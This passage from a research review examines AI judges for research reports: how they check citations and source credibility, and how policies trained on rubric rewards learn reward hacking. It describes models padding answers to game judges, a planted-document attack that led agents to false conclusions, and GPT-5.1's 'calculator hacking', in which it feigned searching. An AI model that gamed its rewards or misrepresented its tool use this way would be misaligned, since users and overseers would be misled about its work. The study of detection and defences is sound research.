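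Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is that they are too strict. The judges rejected at least about 86% of even the subtlest altered claims, and all eight accepted too few citations as relevant. But three of them, including GPT-5.4-mini, accepted too many citations as supporting the claim. Some of their mistakes probably involved unaltered claims. About 40% of claims were unaltered, but only 18.4% of citations passed on support, so many of the citations for unaltered claims must have been poor too.

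The low pass rate also makes the F1 scores a poor guide to how well the judges would do on ordinary reports. If 60% of citations were good and each judge kept the same error rates, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 would rise to about 0.86 and GPT-OSS-120B's to only about 0.69. Two judges that look equal on this benchmark could therefore perform very differently in training.

The labels are another weakness, because the six models that produced the first labels included GPT-5-mini, the top scorer on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer on support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't explain their findings on cost and quality. On the disputed cases that the reviewer settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus's support score fell from 0.750 to 0.672, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.780. The instructions for judging relevance also asked whether the page provided supporting information,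 which blurred the distinction between the two checks. All 624 pairs come from one deliberately corrupted report, so the results may not carry over to other reports.

### Does the page deserve belief?

A judge can check whether a source supports a claim by comparing the two texts, but judging whether the source is reliable requires outside knowledge. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports, has a judge rate the reputation of each cited website from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, and social media and unverified blogs 3 or less. This takes little compute because the judge rates each site only once per report, but a careful specialist's blog could get a low score regardless of its content.

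The judge in SourceBench reads the whole page instead. Jin and colleagues compared its scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages. On a five-point scale, it differed from their average by 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. The examples used to guide the judge came from the same 45 pages, so it may do worse on new pages. Freshness was almost unrelated to the other measures, so a page from a respected publisher is little more likely to be up to date. GPT-5 cited the best sources overall, scoring 89.1 out of 100, compared with 79.9 for Google's top five results. Gensee, a search tool from a company that one of the researchers is affiliated with, came third of the 12 systems.

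Larger tests compare models' judgments with professional ratings of news outlets. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, showed three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets rated unreliable by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. But GPT-4o mini also called a third of the reliable outlets unreliable, and all three models did this more often with right-leaning outlets than with centrist or left-leaning ones. Two of them rejected most outlets that another service rated as medium credibility. Newer models might do better.

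Models can also guess a site's credibility from its name. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 mistook witneygazette.com for a local newspaper and so rated it as moderately credible.

### Outdated and machine-made pages

There is more evidence that AI systems cite old and machine-written pages than that they can recognise such pages. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that 40.7% of the health pages ChatGPT cited dated from before 2020 or had no visible date. Some of those pages may still be correct, but a user can't easily tell which. SourceBench's judge was least accurate on freshness.

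In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. They ran a commercial AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could read, and it flagged about 16% as AI-generated. The flagged share ranged from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's.

The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. However, an AI-generated page can still be accurate, and the study didn't test whether the search engines could have recognised these pages themselves.

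### Agents can believe what a judge would reject

An agent may not make a check that a model could perform. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents supporting false conclusions and attributed them to institutions of varying authority. Five AI models with web search checked each document, and the researchers kept only those all five recognised as misleading. They inserted these into the search results of research agents working on 100 questions.

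Without these documents, no agent reached the false conclusions. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed them. In the standard test with three documents, 61.0% of reports accepted the false conclusion when the documents looked like academic papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Reports also accepted it more often when the documents were attributed to an authoritative institution (61.0%) than to an obscure one (46.2%).

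These results suggest that rewarding an agent for using pages that look authoritative could make it easier to fool. They also suggest that a judge asked to investigate one source at a time might catch what an agent busy with a larger task overlooks, although the documents had been selected because AI models could catch them. Even when agents were told to verify evidence and another agent checked the finished report, one system still accepted the false conclusion in 15% to 62% of reports, depending on the model.

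Repetition can also lead an agent to favour a less trusted source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about fictional people and places. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's information appeared twice, all of them favoured it over the government's. When two different users supported the information but it appeared only once, the models still favoured the government's. A web agent that reads several copies of one press release could make the same mistake.

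### Rewarding credible sources

Evidence on training agents to prefer credible sources is thin. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, come fairly close with WebFilter, an agent they trained to use search operators. These are commands such as "site:", which limits a search to one website, or "after:", which excludes older pages. A correctly formatted answer earns

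R = 0.4 × correctness + 0.2 × usefulness of the operators + 0.4 × word overlap with the answer key

A judge decides the first two terms. If the total is zero but the agent used an operator, the agent still gets 0.1. In the paper's example, an agent looks for the Eiffel Tower on Chinese government websites, finds nothing, answers "Roma" and gets 0.1.

The small bonus raised the share of the agent's queries that used an operator from under 10% to more than 75%. Average accuracy over six question sets, as graded by an AI judge, rose from 59.4% to 61.4%, and adding the judge's score for useful operators raised it to 64.1%. But the reward doesn't measure whether a page is credible. The agent's instructions name Wikipedia and Chinese government sites as trusted sources. The gains may come from narrower searches.

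The "source-aware" reward in *SOAR* doesn't measure credibility either, only whether an answer matches its declared source.

A reward for credible sources could also lead agents to favour particular sources unfairly. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested agents built on 12 models and found that they favoured some sources even when the items offered met the same requirements. Training could create or reduce such preferences, depending on how often a source's items were satisfactory in the training data. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) is about a related risk, that agents will trust a source as a shortcut.

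### Who rates the sources?

A credibility reward needs someone to decide which sources are credible, and professional raters are the obvious choice. NewsGuard, for example, scores outlets from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether they often publish deceptive headlines, and considers those below 60 untrustworthy. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's ratings are stable over time and consistent with other sets of ratings, and that even ordinary people's ratings tend to track those of professional fact-checkers.

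But these scores describe an outlet, not the accuracy of a particular article. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) also warns that judging pages by their site may fail on platforms such as YouTube, which host all kinds of material. Coverage is limited too. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) could match NewsGuard ratings to only 16% of posts that shared a link. Ratings of news outlets are also little help with the many government sites, journals and small specialist pages that research agents cite.

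Popularity rankings cover far more sites but measure something different. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats a site's position in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, as a sign of authority, and finds that the sites agents cite tend to rank higher than those in their search results. An agent could raise a score based on popularity by citing a famous site instead of a better but obscure one.

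No single ranking of sources is correct for every claim. A manufacturer's website is a good source for a product's weight but a poor one for its safety. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although models usually favour newspapers over individuals. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that official accounts can drown out marginalised people who know more.

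Designers could avoid some of these disputes by rewarding features that are easier to check, such as a visible date or a named author with relevant credentials, but it isn't clear that this would improve answers. Jin and colleagues compared nine AI systems on multi-hop questions. Systems whose sources scored higher for factual accuracy tended to answer more questions correctly, but those whose sources had more accountable authors tended to answer fewer correctly. Nine systems are too few to establish either pattern.

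## What happens when agents are trained against these scores?

A judge's results on fixed tests are a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. In 2026 several teams trained models on rubric rewards and tracked the quality of their answers. With a weak judge, the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. A better judge reduced the problem, but answers still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. Most of the models answered without browsing, so the results are indirect evidence about web research.

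### Train on one judge, grade with another

In the basic test, a judge that is cheap to run supplies the reward. At regular intervals, the model answers a separate set of questions, and both this judge and a stronger one grade those answers. They use the same criteria, so any gap between their scores comes from the judges.

A gap between the two judges' scores doesn't by itself show reward hacking, because one judge may score everything higher. But a judge that always scores 20 points higher produces a curve parallel to the other's, so a constant difference can't explain the weaker judge's score rising while the stronger judge's score falls.

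Yang, Guo and colleagues found this pattern in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the stronger judge. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with physician-written criteria, both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's reached 31.2%. GPT-4o mini's score then rose to 72% while Sonnet's declined, widening the gap from 29 points to 44. The decline was larger for a model trained on science questions, whose Sonnet score on ResearchQA, which covers research in many fields, fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found curves of the same shape with simulated raters.

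### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of training judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

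Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

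By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of what the judge counted as new progress. The true share of wrong credits is probably higher, because this count leaves out any criterion that even one panel member accepted. Policy models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Before training, GPT-4o mini had wrongly accepted only about 10% of all medical criteria. The exploitation rate can be much higher because it counts only newly credited criteria, and training reinforces whatever changes the judge's verdict.

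HealthBench, a separate set of health questions, gave similar results. The model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
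- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had left unstated.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic.

For example, if a criterion requires both the year a bridge reopened and the reason it closed, a report that gives only the year might pass. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both models.

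A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. In Leung and colleagues' citation test, GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest at judging support.

### When the rubric leaves things out

A perfect judge would still reward bad answers if the rubric were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the stronger judge. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had these effects:

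| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including specified content, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than to anticipate every way an answer could mislead. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test this explanation by rebalancing the rubrics.

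*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline and offers a different explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in long text.

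The researchers blame the weighted sum that turns criteria into a reward. In a sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important point by collecting several easy ones. They checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name another relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
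| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer that lost its key advice and gained one name would therefore score higher. Developers of research agents could run the same simple check by adding an irrelevant citation to a report, or deleting the contrary evidence, and seeing how the reward changes.

The size of the harm is less certain, because a language model applied the physicians' criteria. Two judges that compared science answers without a rubric also disagreed sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The judges agreed in medicine, where both preferred the untrained model, and in writing, where both preferred the trained one. A developer who grades with one strong judge could reach the wrong conclusion, at least in some subjects.

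### Planting a bias on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Their training reward was

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. The researchers could track the ordinary score separately and see when training began to raise the bonus while lowering that score.

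Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table shows when hacking began alongside an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it, so a value of 1 means no association.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began |
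|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Training on good answers probably makes their incidental features more common, so the model encounters the bonus more often. If the same holds for research agents, they should exploit a judge's bias toward extra citations early, because well-researched answers tend to have more of them.

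A bias in training could do serious damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a planted bias towards self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the start of hacking from the training logs alone. The agent was given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, and narrowed down when the shortcut had spread. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimate of when hacking started was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code also detected all six, but placed the start less accurately. Each of these runs had a single strong bias, so hacking in ordinary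 training may be harder to detect, and detecting it doesn't fix the reward.

### Which results should carry over to web research?

The judges' mistakes should carry over to grading research reports, which involves the same kind of reading. A judge that accepts an answer because it is on topic could easily accept a citation for the same reason, and Onweller and colleagues found many citations that were on topic but didn't support the claim.

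The bias towards adding material should carry over to web agents too. It may be worse for them, because they can always find another fact and another page to cite, while a model that answers from memory can add only what it knows. DR Tulu's changing criteria are partly a response to this bias.

The 28-point fall in appropriateness is a poor guide to the size of the harm because tasks need different amounts of breadth. A frightened parent needs one piece of advice at the top, while someone who asks for a survey of a field wants breadth. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training raised the smaller model's ResearchQA score from 51.8 to 62.9. But Yang, Guo and colleagues saw their steepest fall on ResearchQA, so breadth doesn't make a task safe. They trained for twice as many steps, and their scores peaked near step 200, so the results may differ because of when each team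 stopped. The two teams also used different training questions and judges.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about citations. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' breakdown of ResearchQA, every model met fewer than 1% of the criteria that required a citation, with or without their defence, which is unsurprising because the models had no search tool. None of the studies measured whether training on rubrics makes an agent cite worse sources or leave out contrary evidence.

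### Calculator hacking

In one case from a deployed product, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and describes it as a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

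Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this and 19 other undesirable things. They took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A model graded the replies. After GPT-5.4's release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with it.

| | Calculator hacking per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in use | 11.0 |
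| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, in use | 35.2 |

The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. This 21-fold error was the largest for any of the 20 behaviours. The researchers had fixed the forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real results. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product, and name tool use as a central difficulty. An offline test of a search agent could miss bad behaviour for the same reason.

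The observed rate is about one turn in 2,800. The rate is probably higher for people who use search, because the total includes turns that didn't require browsing.

Calling the behaviour reward hacking implies that training rewarded it, but doesn't identify which part of the reward was at fault. A reward that counted browser calls without checking their content would give full credit for a sum typed into the browser. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught the behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release, so such audits can reveal a new behaviour even when they misjudge how common it will be.

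### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues reasoned that a shortcut is worth learning only if it reliably raises the reward. At each training step, their method removes a random share of the criteria from the reward. All the answers to a question in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Randomly removing criteria does not change the ranking of answers on average, but it adds noise when an answer's lead depends on very few criteria. Suppose answer A is 4 points ahead of its group on one criterion, and answer B is 1 point ahead on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But A loses its whole lead half the time, while B loses its whole lead only one time in 16. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion therefore gives a less reliable signal than broad improvement.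 The researchers present this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from the stronger judge.

| | Health: peak | Health: average, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
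| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline without stopping it. By step 600, the ResearchQA score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria and 16.4 points with half of them dropped. The advantage lasted in a longer training run of two full passes through the data. Smaller models gained less consistently, and the smallest gained nothing on health questions when half the criteria were dropped.

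The method needs only one changed line of code and no additional calls to the judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, also did worse than no defence, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents a defence called ProRubric, which changes how criteria combine. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

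Requiring all the criteria in a group to hold, instead of adding up their scores, changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each of two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 30%. With a weighted sum, improving any of them by ten percentage points adds 0.033 to the average reward. If all three must hold and success on each is independent, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243. Improving an easy criterion to 100% then adds 0.027, while improving the hard one to 40% adds 0.081.

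The researchers also tried simpler changes on the same medical questions:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

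Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the decline. Asking the judge for one overall score is much simpler than ProRubric and worked about as well in medicine, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

ProRubric recovered a little over a third of the lost appropriateness, but the model still finished well below its starting score. It also slowed the loss. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps with a weighted sum, but only to 50.3 with ProRubric. By the end of training, the ProRubric run had fallen to 35.3. An answer can still score higher by adding material that satisfies another group, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained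 model's. A model must also rewrite every rubric once before training, and the researchers did not measure the judge's overhead during training. On ResearchQA, where breadth is part of the task, ProRubric scored one or two points below the weighted sum.

In medicine, training the model to imitate good example answers led to an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than training with any of these rewards. But the smaller model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, and imitation requires someone to supply the good answers.

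### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's loopholes before the agent does. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the answer is bad. A third model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and a fourth checks that the revision keeps the useful criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the loop repairs the rubric.

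On pairs of answers where the better one was already known, RubricArmor's rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing bad answers. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

The researchers also trained three small models on the rubrics. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that adjusted for length or style, which suggests less padding. But the researchers did not track the gap between the scores of the training judge and those of a stronger judge, so the results don't show whether the repairs prevent reward hacking or only delay it.

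The repairs take several rounds of model calls for every rubric, but each rubric needs repairing only once. The repairs also depend on the model that confirms the faults, which would probably miss omitted evidence unless it could search.

### Process credit for correct answers only

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to web research. The models answered multi-hop questions from about 128,000 tokens of text, which included pages that a search agent had opened or seen in its results. They could not search for themselves. Like C-GRPO's, the reward added a bonus of up to 0.3 for correct answers only, but the bonus depended on naming the people, places and other entities on the path to the answer.

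| Training | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 53.7 |
| Process credit for every attempt | 57.1 |
| Process credit for correct attempts only | 59.0 |

When every attempt could earn process credit, a wrong answer could get up to 0.3 for listing names, so the total reward ended up higher even though the model gave fewer correct answers and named fewer of the right entities. It still did better than a model rewarded for the answer alone. In *Chaining the Evidence*, a bonus for wrong answers led to worse results than no bonus, so the harm depends on the setting.

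Restricting the credit to correct answers stops a model from hacking the reward with a wrong answer, but the model can still pad a correct one with names. In *LongTraceRL*, answers grew until many hit the length limit around step 120 and earned nothing, which pushed the model back towards shorter ones. The paper reports each model's best checkpoint, so the scores don't show whether quality would have declined with more training. The restriction adds no computation, but the method requires an answer key and a list of entities.

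### Stopping at the peak

Stopping training in time can matter more than dropping criteria. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' runs, the model trained on all criteria peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA, ten points above the later average of the model with half its criteria dropped. A developer who could recognise the peak would gain little from dropping criteria.

The training judge's score is no help in finding the peak, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and measure how probable the model would find those answers without the rubric:

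gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the judge's score showed no sign that training should stop.

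This works only if training improves the answers before it harms them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had already fallen 20 points by step 50. The gap also measures progress towards the rubric, so it may keep improving while the model gets worse at something the rubric omits.
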